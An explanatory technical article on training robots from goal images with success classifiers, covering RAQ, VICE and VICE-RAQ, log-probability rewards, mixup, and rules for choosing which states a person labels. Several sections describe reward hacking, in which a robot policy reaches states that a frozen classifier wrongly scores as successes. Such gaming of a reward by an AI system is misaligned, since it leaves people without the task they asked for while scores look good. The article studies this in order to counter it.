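# Asking a person to label the states a robot's success classifier rates highly

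## What problem are the queries meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ) teaches a robot a task from pictures. A person supplies pictures of the finished task, a program learns from them to score what the robot's camera sees, and the robot practises until it reaches states that score well. Some of those states are not successes, so during training the program picks a few states and asks a person whether the task is done in each one. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) described the method in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* and tried it on a robot arm at the University of California, Berkeley.

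Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the robot receives an observation, here a camera image that can stand for the state of the world, and takes an action, which affects the next image. The policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose actions. The reward is a number attached to each step, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an attempt. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states this as the goal of the whole field. Many methods also keep a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards, so that the policy can train on old experience many times. This reuse matters when new experience can only be collected by running a physical arm.

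### Why the reward is hard to program

Someone has to write the robot's reward function. This is often easy in a simulator, because the program has access to every object's position and can compute, say, the distance from a mug to a coaster. A camera supplies only coloured pixels, so the mug's position is not directly available. Engineers have usually added sensors for the task at hand. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists several examples: a thermal camera or a scale to judge pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. These sensors are no use for the next task. In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, a blog post about the Berkeley work, Singh (2019) calls this instrumentation a bottleneck and points out that a robot in an ordinary room would have none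 of it.

Extra sensors don't always help. A cloth draped over a box, for example, has no single position to measure. When the Berkeley group rewarded the arm only for bringing its gripper close to the end point, the arm moved there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

Showing what the finished task looks like takes much less effort. Singh's examples are a glass with this much wine in it, clothes folded like this, and a table set like this. But one picture is a poor definition of success. If the reward measures how closely the camera image matches the picture, pixel by pixel, it also depends on irrelevant details such as the arm's position. A picture also shows only one successful outcome, when a fork can lie to the right of a plate wherever the plate stands, and a book can go into any of several empty slots on a shelf. The robot needs a classifier that recognises the whole range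 of successful outcomes.

### From goal examples to a reward

A success classifier is a model that takes an image and gives the probability p that it shows a success. In the Berkeley work, it is a convolutional neural network. The classifier is trained on goal examples, which are pictures a person supplied of the completed task, and negative examples, which are pictures of the task not completed. Goal examples are labeled 1 and negative examples 0. Training adjusts the network to lower a quantity called cross-entropy, to which each goal example adds −log p and each negative example adds −log(1 − p). At a score of 0.9, a goal example adds 0.11 and a negative example adds 2.30. An image in neither set adds nothing, whatever its score, and most of what follows depends on this.

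The usual way of turning p into a reward is to take its natural logarithm:

reward = log p(success | state)

| Probability of success, p | Reward for one step | Total for 100 such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −10.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −69.3 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −460.5 |

The reward is never positive, so a policy does best by reaching states with p near 1, where the reward is close to zero, and staying there. Suppose p is 0.01 until the task is done and 0.9 afterwards. In an attempt of 100 steps, a robot that finishes after 20 steps gets a total reward of about −101, and one that finishes after 50 gets about −236. The total therefore favours speed, although nobody programmed a preference for it.

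The logarithm comes from a line of work that treats control as a problem of inference, which is the starting point of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018). This approach treats "success at this step" as a random event and infers which actions to expect given that the event happened. The probability of the event is e raised to the power of the reward, so the reward is the logarithm of the probability. Adding the rewards of an attempt is therefore equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and under a policy with a high total, success probably holds at every step.

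Fu and colleagues trained a simulated robot to throw a block at a target under two readings of success, either at any one step or at all steps. The "any step" policy threw the block through the target and came within 0.25 of it at the closest point. The "all steps" policy made a short toss that left the block lying nearby, and came within 0.36. The "all steps" reading makes more sense for a mug that should end up on a coaster and stay there.

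There is also a practical reason to use the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. Murphy calls a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else a sparse reward. Almost every state gets the same reward, so the robot has no usable feedback until it happens to succeed. Classifier scores tend to rise gradually as the scene comes to resemble the goal examples, and the logarithm magnifies differences between low scores. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the reward. States rated 0.99 and 1.0 get almost the same reward.

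Xie and colleagues instead used the classifier's probability itself as the reward, but set the reward to zero below a threshold. They did this because the probabilities were not always well calibrated and they wanted to limit the effect of false positives, which are states the classifier rates as successes although the task is not done. A threshold can remove the reward for a failure that scores 0.6, but not for one that scores 1.0.

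### What happens when the classifier is frozen

A robot in training is good at finding failures that the classifier scores 1.0. A video in Singh's blog post shows an example. The task was to push a green object onto a red marker, with a success classifier as the reward. A graph in the corner of the video shows the classifier's output climbing to 1.0 while the green object is still not on the marker. The arm is moving in what Singh calls a "peculiar way", unlike anything in the negative examples, and the classifier rates the resulting images as certain successes.

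A false positive rated p = 1.0 earns a reward of log 1.0 = 0, the highest possible, so finishing the task could not earn the robot more per step. It may well earn less in total. Suppose an odd arm movement reaches p = 1.0 after 5 steps, pushing the object to the marker takes 20, and p = 0.01 until then. The odd movement earns a total of about −23 and the real push about −92. These figures are only illustrative, but a false positive that is easier to reach than the goal will always have this advantage. The policy learns to go to the false positive because the reward favours it. This is classifier exploitation, a special case of what Murphy and others call reward hacking, in which the policy maximises the reward as written but the result is not what the user had in mind.

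Fu and colleagues measured the same thing in simulation. They trained a classifier to tell success states from states that a random policy had visited, froze it, and used it to train a policy for pushing a block to a target. They report that the policy "maximizes the log-probability objective to its limit" without bringing the block to the target, and the block ended 0.25 away. Their method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier with the states the policy visits as negative examples. With VICE, the block ended 0.09 away.

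A classifier can look accurate before the policy is trained and still fail badly during training, because its accuracy is tested on images much like those in its own training set. Those images come from random movements, and the classifier can separate them from the goal examples using any visual cue that works, such as the position of the arm. During training, the policy moves toward whatever states score highest. The robot can therefore end up spending its time in a region where the scores are wrongly high, even if that region is too small to noticeably affect average accuracy. If the classifier is frozen, nothing in the training run will lower those scores.

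Singh concludes that the negative examples must cover every part of the space the robot might visit. That is a lot to ask of ordinary users, since Xie and colleagues already considered it time-consuming and counter-intuitive for them to supply any negative examples. The requirement is also somewhat circular, because the states the robot visits depend on the policy, which depends on the classifier, which depends on the negatives chosen beforehand.

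People who know the task can anticipate some of the classifier's mistakes. *PAKT* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robots by physically guiding them, still uses frozen success classifiers, with about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. An operator steers the robot through short runs and holds down a button while the scene counts as a success. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a part pushed only halfway in or a memory module touching the wrong slot, and these reduce false positives during training. But near misses are failures an engineer can foresee. The peculiar arm movement in the Berkeley video was not a near miss, and it's hard to see who would have thought to photograph it.

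Larger models with broader training have not eliminated the problem. Robometer is a general-purpose reward model that scores a robot's attempt from camera frames and a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) froze Robometer and used its success probability to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts that failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. On a real Franka arm, the Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

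The drawer result is milder than the Berkeley one because the robot also got better at the real task, but it is more worrying in one respect, since someone who watched only the success rate would have seen nothing wrong. Checking the reward model's accuracy would not have helped much either. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer one, the figure fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most failures were clumsy attempts that any classifier would reject, so the overall figure hid the model's weakness on the wrong-drawer failures, which were the ones that mattered. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, had already reported a similar fault in another reward model, RoboReward, which frequently gave 5 out of 5 in cluttered scenes when the robot handled the wrong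 object.

### Between no labels and every label

Using a frozen classifier takes the least human effort, since the person only supplies examples at the start. But the policy can then exploit any mistakes the classifier makes.

At the other extreme, a person labels every state the robot visits, in effect acting as the reward function. The only false positives left are the person's own mistakes, but the labelling is far too much work. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* reports that a training run involves tens to hundreds of thousands of states. At two seconds a picture, labelling 100,000 pictures would take about 56 hours, for one task. Fu and colleagues tested this extreme in simulation, where a program can supply the true labels. The policy learned the desired behaviour but needed far more practice than with VICE. A yes or no for each state, however accurate,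 is a sparse reward, without the graded scores a classifier gives to states on the way to the goal.

Queries are a compromise between the two. A query shows a person one state and asks whether it is a success. The classifier still computes the reward for every step, so the robot keeps its graded signal, and the person's answers are added to the classifier's training set. The "no" answers matter most because each one is a negative example from a state the robot has actually reached, which nobody could collect in advance. Retraining on it lowers that state's score and may also lower the scores of states that look similar. A few dozen answers per task were enough when the Berkeley group combined RAQ with VICE, a combination they call VICE-RAQ.

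Because the person can label only a few states, it matters which ones they see. Early in training the replay buffer consists mostly of obvious failures, so a person shown a random sample would mostly answer "no" to images that the classifier already scores near zero. Active learning means choosing which items to have labelled so that a model learns as much as possible from a small number of labels. It suits cases where unlabelled items are plentiful but labels take a lot of effort to get, as when a robot fills its buffer with images all day. The formula that chooses the items is the selection rule, and the number of queries allowed in one training run is the query budget.

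Murphy describes active learning as querying an unknown function at chosen points to learn the whole function, and Bayesian optimization as querying it only to find the point where it is largest. Learning a robot's reward doesn't fit either description neatly. The classifier has to be right about the states the policy reaches, especially those with high scores, but its errors on scenes the robot will never produce do no harm, however many there are. The states it has to be right about change whenever the policy or the classifier does.

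## How does training with queries run, step by step?

RAQ adds one step, the query, to ordinary training with a success classifier. The rest of the loop determines how much a single answer affects training.

### The RAQ loop

Training starts from a small set of labelled images, some of the finished task and some not. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* then sets out this procedure:

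1. Train the success classifier on the labelled set.
2. Let the robot act under its current policy, and store each step in the replay buffer as an image, an action and the image that followed.
3. Draw random batches of steps from the buffer, score their images with the current classifier, and update the policy with log p as the reward.
4. At fixed intervals, find the image with the highest p among those collected since the last query, and ask the person whether it shows a success.
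5. Add that image to the labelled set, with label 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and train the classifier further on the enlarged set.
6. Return to step 2, until the policy stops improving or the run has used up its budget of robot steps or queries.

The paper's text describes step 1, but its pseudocode leaves it out. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Real World Robot Learning* (2021), adds the missing line. The omission matters to anyone coding the method from the pseudocode, because without step 1 the classifier would start with random weights and the robot would learn from meaningless scores until the first query.

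Step 3 uses an algorithm known as soft actor-critic, which trains two networks side by side. The critic estimates how much total reward will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The actor is the policy. It assigns probabilities to actions, and training shifts those probabilities toward actions with high estimates from the critic. "Soft" refers to a bonus for unpredictability. At each step the algorithm counts not just the reward but

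reward − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability density that the policy gives to action a in state s. Rare actions have a small π and so a large bonus, which keeps the robot trying different movements. The same −log π appears again in VICE.

The buffer in step 2 contains no rewards. Soft actor-critic normally computes a reward once, when the robot takes the step, and stores it. RAQ recomputes the reward each time it draws the step from the buffer. Suppose the classifier rates an odd arm position at 0.99, and the robot visits it 500 times before a person says "no". With stored rewards, those 500 steps would stay at −0.01 each, and the policy would keep learning that the position is excellent. If retraining lowers the score to 0.05, RAQ gives each of those steps a reward of −3.0 the next time it draws it, so one answer corrects old experience as well as new. The robot's behaviour probably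 changes more slowly than its rewards, because the critic learned its estimates from the old rewards and needs further updates to lower them.

An answer changes the classifier more when the score was further from the correct label. The last layer of the network produces a raw number, the logit, which a fixed formula converts to a probability p between 0 and 1. Under the cross-entropy loss, an image labelled 0 pushes its logit down with a strength of p, and an image labelled 1 pushes it up with a strength of 1 − p. For an image rated 0.98, a "no" therefore pushes 49 times as hard as a "yes". A "yes" still helps hold that image's score up when later "no" answers lower the scores of similar images, but most of the correction in RAQ comes from "no" answers. The program asks about the highest-rated image because a false positive does harm only if it scores highly.

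The search in step 4 covers only the images collected since the last query. A false positive with the second-highest score in its interval can be queried later only if the robot returns to that state. The robot often will, because the policy is trained to reach high-scoring states.

RAQ's main weakness is that its classifier doesn't learn from the images the person leaves unlabeled. A run on a real arm collects thousands of images, and the person labels well under 1% of them. The policy does learn from the rest.

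### What VICE does with the unlabelled images

VICE uses all of those images by treating every state the robot visits as a negative example. Its classifier, known as a discriminator, learns to distinguish the person's goal examples from the robot's own states. As Singh describes it, the program improves the policy while holding the classifier fixed, then retrains the classifier on the states the new policy produced, and repeats both steps until the classifier can't distinguish the robot's states from the goal examples. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to detect them. The robot's states can never fully match the goal examples, because every attempt includes the approach to the goal as well as the goal.

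This alternation counters classifier exploitation without a person's help, because when the policy visits a state that the classifier wrongly rates as a success, those visits lower the state's score. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, offers VICE as one way to specify a reward, both for this reason and because the user doesn't need to provide negative examples.

The discriminator has a particular form:

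D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the goal examples rather than from the robot. It depends on f, a score output by a neural network, and on π, the policy's probability density for the action. Training the discriminator changes only f. The program can compute π directly because it runs the policy. If f = 3 and π = 1, then D = e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.95. If the policy is much more likely to take that action, say with π = 20, the state and action are weaker evidence of a goal example, and the same f gives a D of only about 0.5.

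The reason for this form becomes clear when the formula is rearranged. Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(f)/π, and taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a | s)

The left-hand side is the reward that Fu and colleagues derived for the policy. The right-hand side is what soft actor-critic maximises when its reward is f. The program can therefore use f as the reward, and soft actor-critic adds the −log π term. The 2018 pseudocode for VICE omits the step that converts D to a reward, which Singh's thesis adds as a separate line.

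Once training converges, f should equal log p(success), the reward in RAQ. Until then, f is unbounded and can be positive, whereas RAQ's reward can't exceed zero. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also trains robots from goal images, uses a simpler variant in which the reward is the classifier's logit, with the −log π term left out.

### Making VICE fast enough for a real arm

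The original VICE trained on-policy. Each update used only experience from the current policy, so training took millions of steps. A real arm takes tens of thousands of steps in a few hours. The Berkeley group therefore switched VICE to soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from anything in the replay buffer.

The discriminator's negatives then come from the buffer too, and most of them were produced by earlier policies. Strictly, the program should correct for this with importance weights, which count an old state for more or less according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* omits the weights, citing earlier work that found this possible both in theory and in practice.

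Dropping them slows the response to a newly discovered false positive. Suppose the buffer holds 19,000 states, the robot has spent its last 250 steps at a false positive, and each discriminator batch contains 128 negatives. On average, only 1.7 of those negatives will show the false positive, whereas nearly all of them could in on-policy training. The discriminator should still learn to lower the false positive's score, because no goal example pushes the score back up and the false positive's share of the buffer grows as long as the robot keeps returning to it.

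Another difficulty is that the photographs don't include actions, which the formula for D needs. The original VICE required goal examples with both a state and an action, but a person who photographs a mug on a coaster can hardly say which motor command belongs with the picture. In the Berkeley version, f depends on the image alone, but π(a | s) in the denominator still requires an action. The program gets one by feeding the goal picture to the current policy and sampling an action from it.

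The justification for sampling the missing actions from the policy applies to the end of training. By then the policy should act as an expert would, so the sampled actions have the same distribution as the missing ones, and training settles at the same point as it would with real actions. The argument doesn't cover early training, when the policy has learned almost nothing and the sampled actions are arbitrary. Evidence that training gets through that stage has to come from experiments.

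### The VICE-RAQ loop

Off-policy VICE still learns what success looks like only from the pictures supplied at the start. Fu and colleagues used between 500 and 10,000 success states per task. With only 80 pictures, the discriminator can memorise them. Suppose it trains on 10 batches for every 1,000 robot steps, with 128 goal examples in each batch. Over a run of 19,000 steps, it will train on each of the 80 pictures about 300 times, but on the average state in the buffer only slightly more than once. A discriminator that has memorised the pictures will reject any success that looks different.

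VICE-RAQ uses the person's answers to enlarge the set of goal examples as training goes on:

1. Start with the goal examples alone, and with an untrained policy and discriminator.
2. Let the robot act, and store each step without a reward.
3. Draw goal examples, with actions sampled from the current policy, and draw negatives from the buffer. Update f to tell them apart.
4. Draw steps from the buffer, compute the reward f(s) for each, and update the policy.
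5. At fixed intervals, show the person the image with the highest f since the last query.
6. If the answer is "yes", add the image to the goal examples. If it is "no", change nothing.
7. Return to step 2.

RAQ updates its classifier only when an answer arrives, while VICE-RAQ updates its classifier, the discriminator, throughout training. In the simulated experiments, the researchers updated the discriminator at the end of every epoch of 1,000 robot steps, in batches of 256. They tried 5, 10 and 100 updates per epoch and found that 10 worked well everywhere, though 5 was slightly better for VICE-RAQ on a door-opening task. In the code released with *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, an example command for the door task sets a query every 10 epochs. The discriminator therefore trains on 50 to 100 batches between queries, and most of the change in its scores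 comes from the robot's own experience.

### What "yes" and "no" do in VICE-RAQ

In VICE-RAQ, a "no" in step 6 adds nothing to the classifier's training, because the state is already in the buffer, where every state counts as a negative. In RAQ, by contrast, a "no" corrects a false positive. The pseudocode for VICE-RAQ in both the paper and the thesis has no instruction for a "no". A failure that a person has confirmed carries the same weight as any other state the robot has passed through. A programmer could sample confirmed failures more often than other states, but the published algorithm doesn't.

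A "yes" matters because VICE treats every state in the buffer as a negative, even those in which the robot has completed the task. This does little harm if the goal examples include many similar pictures, since these push the state's score back up. But training will tend to push the score of a new kind of success toward zero, because no goal examples resemble it.

Suppose the robot gets a book onto the shelf in a way not shown in any of the 80 goal examples. The program queries the person about the new state, the person says "yes", and the state becomes the 81st goal example. It also stays in the buffer, so the discriminator now trains on the same image under both labels. Suppose the buffer holds 19,000 states, the total collected in the group's real bookshelf run, and each batch of 256 contains 128 goal examples and 128 states from the buffer.

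- As a goal example, the new state turns up 128/81 = 1.58 times per batch.
- As a negative, it turns up 128/19,000 = 0.0067 times per batch, or once in about 148 batches.

The positive label is about 235 times as frequent as the negative one. For an image that appears under both labels, cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the fraction of appearances labelled 1. Here, a single "yes" has raised that fraction, and so the target score for this state, from 0 to 235/236, or 0.996.

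The calculation assumes that the robot reached the new kind of success only once. If the robot learns to repeat that success, the buffer fills with similar states, which all count as negatives. The table shows what happens if the discriminator can't tell those states apart and the person has confirmed only one of them. The last column gives the reward f in the simple case where π(a | s) = 1.

| Similar states in the buffer | Appearances per batch as a goal example | Appearances per batch as a negative | Resulting D | Reward f |
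|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.007 | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 6.7 | 0.19 | −1.5 |

These numbers are illustrative. A real network scores all images with the same weights, so the other 80 goal examples also affect the new state's score, and a few dozen batches may not be enough to reach the target.

Still, a success does earn less reward as the robot gets better at producing it, which is a little odd. This need not mislead the policy as long as the success scores above the alternatives, and failures that resemble no goal example have no positive examples to raise their scores. More "yes" answers also help keep a success's score up. If 10 of 90 goal examples showed the new kind of success, 1,000 similar states in the buffer would leave D at 0.68 instead of 0.19.

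### Smoothing the scores with mixup

A discriminator can be right about every image and still give a sparse reward. A neural network's output can change sharply after a small change in its input, so a mug might score 0.001 at ten centimetres from the coaster, 0.001 at nine, and close to 1 only on the coaster itself. If the scores were 0.10 at ten centimetres and 0.15 at nine, log p would rise from −2.30 to −1.90, and the robot would learn from a push that helped only slightly.

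VICE makes this problem worse because the states on the way to the goal are all in the buffer as negatives. The better the discriminator separates them from the goal examples, the closer their scores come to zero. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which trains robots with VICE classifiers, warns that an accurate classifier can make the reward sparse. The paper's reward is −log(1 − p), which is especially flat when p is small. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.10 to that reward, whereas it would add 2.3 to a reward of log p.

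The Berkeley group smoothed the scores with mixup, a way of training on blends of images. The program takes two images s₁ and s₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, picks a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

- the image λs₁ + (1 − λ)s₂
- the label λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

With λ = 0.7, blending a goal example with a state from the buffer gives an image that is 70% goal and 30% buffer state, with a label of 0.7. A score of 0.7 on that image gives a cross-entropy of 0.61 and a score of 0.99 gives 1.39, so training penalises the network for being too confident. Over many such blends, the network learns to change its output gradually between one training image and another.

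The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a larger α makes near-equal blends more common. The group used α = 1, which makes every value of λ equally likely. Mixup probably also makes the goal examples harder to memorise, because the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice.

Mixing two images of a mug in different places produces two faint mugs, not one mug halfway between them, so mixup can't guarantee that the score rises steadily during an actual push. Consistent with this, mixup slightly worsened performance on pushing a mug in simulation, though it greatly helped with opening a door and picking up a ball.

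*Self-Improving Robots* combines mixup with random crops and shifts of the images and with spectral normalization, which limits how sharply each layer of the network can respond to its input. *MURAL* (2021), a method for learning from examples of successful outcomes, computes a state's probability of success by comparing how well a classifier could fit that state if it were labeled 1 with how well it could if the label were 0. In the simplest case, where the classifier treats every state separately, a state that has appeared n times as a negative and never as a success scores 1/(n + 2). An unvisited state scores 0.5, and a state visited eight times scores 0.1, whereas an ordinary classifier would give zero after the first visit. The robot therefore still has some reason to explore rarely visited places, even if no goal example resembles them.

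## Why ask about the highest-rated state and not the most doubtful one?

A common approach in active learning is to ask about whatever the classifier finds hardest to judge. RAQ instead asks about the state that the classifier is most confident is a success. Let S be the set of states the robot has visited since the last query, and let p(s) be the classifier's probability that state s is a success. The highest-rated rule picks

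query = the s in S with the largest log p(s)

The logarithm rises with p, so this is also the state with the largest p. The ambiguity rule picks

query = the s in S with the largest H(s), where H(s) = −p(s) log p(s) − (1 − p(s)) log(1 − p(s))

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable the answer is if the classifier's probability p is right. H is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p = 0.5, so the rule picks the state whose p is closest to 0.5.

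Suppose a robot has to push a mug onto a coaster and has visited five states since the last query. The classifier's scores in this example are invented.

| State | Success? | p | Reward, log p | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug at the far end of the table | No | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.10 |
| Mug halfway to the coaster | No | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.61 |
| Mug tilted on the coaster's edge | No | 0.55 | −0.60 | 0.69 |
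| Mug on the coaster | Yes | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Arm twisted in front of the camera, mug not moved | No | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

The highest-rated rule picks the twisted arm, and the ambiguity rule picks the tilted mug. Ranked by entropy, the twisted arm comes last of the five states, behind even the mug at the far end of the table.

The person answers "no" whether the query is about the twisted arm or the tilted mug. Suppose retraining lowers the queried state's score to 0.05 and leaves the other four alone. If the query was about the twisted arm, its reward drops from −0.01 to −3.00, and the mug on the coaster becomes the best-rewarded state. If the query was about the tilted mug, its reward drops from −0.60 to −3.00, but the policy can still earn −0.01 by going to the twisted-arm state. Both answers make the classifier more accurate, but only the one about the arm changes which state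 earns the most.

The false positive in Singh's video had a score of 1.0, so its entropy was zero and the ambiguity rule would have picked almost any other state first.

Entropy rises with p as long as p is below 0.5, so the two rules pick the same state if every state since the last query scores below 0.5. They can differ only once the classifier rates a state as more likely than not to be a success.

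### The argument for the highest-rated rule

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* argues that only states the classifier rates as successes can be false positives, that the policy learns to reach those states, and that negative examples are easy to get. A robot that is still learning fails often, so there is little point in asking a person to confirm another failure.

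The main reason to ask about the twisted arm, rated 0.99, rather than the tilted mug, rated 0.55, is that the reward draws the policy to it. Both states are false positives, so the definition of a false positive gives no reason to prefer either. Negatives are easy to get, which is a good argument against asking about random states, but it doesn't rule out asking about a state rated 0.5, because such a state isn't an obvious failure.

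Even this holds only approximately, because the policy maximises the total reward of an attempt, while the rule compares single states. Suppose p is 0.01 at the start of a 100-step attempt, and the robot can reach a false positive rated 0.7 after 5 steps or a real success rated 0.95 after 20, then stay there. The total reward is about −57 for the false positive and −96 for the success, so the policy should go to the false positive. But if the robot happens to reach the success even once between queries, the rule picks the success for labelling. It picks the false positive, which allows the error to be corrected, only when the robot stops reaching the success and the false positive becomes the highest-rated state left.

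The RAQ researchers tried entropy and reported that it worked poorly. They published no figures for the comparison, even in the appendix, so readers can't tell how large the difference was, which tasks it appeared on, or whether it held across repeated runs. The instructions for the code released with *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* list five algorithms, none described as an entropy version.

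The paper's introduction mentions "uncertainty estimates" in connection with the queries, but the algorithm picks the state with the highest probability of success. Someone who coded the method from the introduction could easily end up with the ambiguity rule. The discussion section proposes selection criteria based on model uncertainty as future work, so the researchers evidently didn't conclude from the poor result with entropy that uncertainty is a bad criterion in general.

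Entropy here is computed from a single network, which can be confidently wrong about an image unlike any in its training set. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) lists underestimating true uncertainty among the failings of methods that use a single classifier. Disagreement among several classifiers might expose a false positive for which one network's entropy is low.

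### When the rule wastes queries

Once the robot can do the task, the highest-rated state in most intervals will be a success that looks much like the last one. In RAQ, a "yes" to a state already rated 0.99 barely changes the classifier, and ten such answers change it about as much as one "yes" to a state rated 0.90. These late queries are more useful for checking the classifier than for training it, since they would reveal a new false positive rated above the successes.

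Near-duplicates also come mostly from "yes" answers. After a "yes", the same kind of state stays at the top and is likely to be the next query as well, whereas after a "no", retraining lowers the scores of similar images and a different kind of state can rank highest. The formula doesn't compare candidates with the states a person has already labelled. The program chooses only from states visited since the last query, so it can't show the same frame twice, but it can show an almost identical one from the next attempt.

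Scores can also saturate. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability computed from a logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. The reward is then exactly 0, and the rule can't rank the states that share it. If an interval contains 200 real successes and 10 false positives, all at 1.0, the choice depends on how the code breaks ties, and it often picks the first one. Ranking by the logit avoids the ties, and VICE-RAQ avoids most of them because its score f has no upper limit. But the gap between logits of 18 and 20 is poor evidence about which state is the mistake.

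### Successes the rule will not find

If the classifier rates a successful state at 0.02, the person will be asked to label it only if every other state in the interval scores even lower. The policy also has no incentive to return to that state, so the mistake can last for the whole run. The ambiguity rule, which picks the state rated closest to 0.5, is little better, because 0.02 is also far from 0.5.

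Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured how badly this can go when they trained classifiers to find rare kinds of text. In one task the target was hate speech against religious groups, about 1.3% of a set of social media comments. The 50 hateful comments in the starting set were all directed at Muslims. Each selection rule then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling, and the researchers tested how much of the hate speech against other religious groups the final classifier could recognise:

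- The ambiguity rule led to a classifier that found 2% of it.
- Random selection led to 17%.
- A rule that ignored the classifier's scores, and chose comments unlike those already labelled, led to 55%.

The classifier had confidently rejected the other kinds of hate speech, so the ambiguity rule seldom chose them. But the rule did better on a set of news articles with one topic left out of the starting examples, where it led to a classifier that found 90% of the missing topic, against 56% for random selection. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the difference depends on how well the classifier could separate the target class at the start. They didn't test the highest-rated rule, but it uses the same scores, so there is little reason to expect it to find more of the successes that the classifier confidently rejects.

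For a robot, though, a missed success is usually less harmful than a false positive, because the robot needs only one way of doing the task. Singh reports that in the bookshelf task, the robot usually put the book in the nearest open slot. If the classifier wrongly rejected that slot, the robot could still put the book in another, though this would take longer. Missed successes become a serious problem when the classifier rejects every kind of success the robot can reach, because then the only high scores left are false positives.

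### Does the argument hold in VICE-RAQ?

The false-positive argument mostly fails in VICE-RAQ, where a "no" about the twisted arm would add nothing to training.

If f ranks the same five states in the same order, the highest-rated rule queries the twisted arm, and the ambiguity rule, using the same scores, queries the tilted mug. Both queries get a "no". Neither rule picks the mug on the coaster, the only state that would have added a goal example. The highest-rated rule will probably query that state sooner than the ambiguity rule, since the discriminator's own training should lower the twisted arm's score and leave the mug on the coaster at the top.

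Asking about the highest-rated state still makes sense if the goal is to find successes and only "yes" answers count, because a "yes" is most likely there. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a mathematical problem called active search, where the aim is to find as many members of a class as possible. With one round of choices left, the best strategy is to take the candidates with the highest probabilities, which *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) describes as "pure exploitation".

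If the program can ask again later, the state with the highest probability of success may be the wrong one to ask about now. Suppose it has two queries left. State A has a 0.6 chance of being a success and resembles no other state. State B has a 0.5 chance, but other states are just like it, and all of them are successes if B is.

- Asking about A and then B gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 expected successes.
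- Asking about B first gives 0.5, plus a certain success half the time and a 0.6 chance from A the other half, for a total of 1.3.

Garnett and colleagues proved that a strategy that looks further ahead can beat a more short-sighted one by any margin. Asking about the highest-rated state is therefore guaranteed to be the best choice only for the last query in the budget, and only if the scores are accurate probabilities of success. The discriminator's scores are not accurate probabilities, because its negative training examples can include successes.

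Getting the most "yes" answers isn't quite the right aim either, because VICE-RAQ gains most from a success unlike the 80 or so goal examples it started with. Such a success is likely to score low, and a state that scores high probably does so because it resembles a picture the person has already supplied. The rule therefore tends to get the "yes" answers that help the classifier least, although a success only somewhat different from the goal examples may score high enough to become a query and still be useful.

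### The same choice in text retrieval

The same choice arose in document classification long before it did in robotics. Lewis and Gale called choosing the highest-rated documents relevance sampling and choosing the most ambiguous ones uncertainty sampling. They considered relevance sampling reasonable for someone searching for documents, who wants to see the relevant ones anyway. But they wrote that, for training a classifier, it works less well as the classifier improves and tends to select redundant examples.

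They compared the rules on Associated Press headlines, using 319,463 for training and 51,991 for testing. The classifiers had to recognise ten rare categories, each making up between 0.07% and 0.5% of the training headlines. Every run started with three headlines from the category, and the selection rule then chose four more to label in each of 249 rounds. The researchers repeated each run ten times from different starting headlines. They scored the final classifier by F1, which combines the share of the category it finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

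Uncertainty sampling had the higher average in all ten categories, though in one of them every method came close to zero. It averaged 0.65 on stories about Burma, compared with 0.20 for relevance sampling, and 0.64 on stories about savings bonds, compared with 0.54. On its own, this is strong evidence against labeling the highest-rated items when the goal is a generally accurate classifier.

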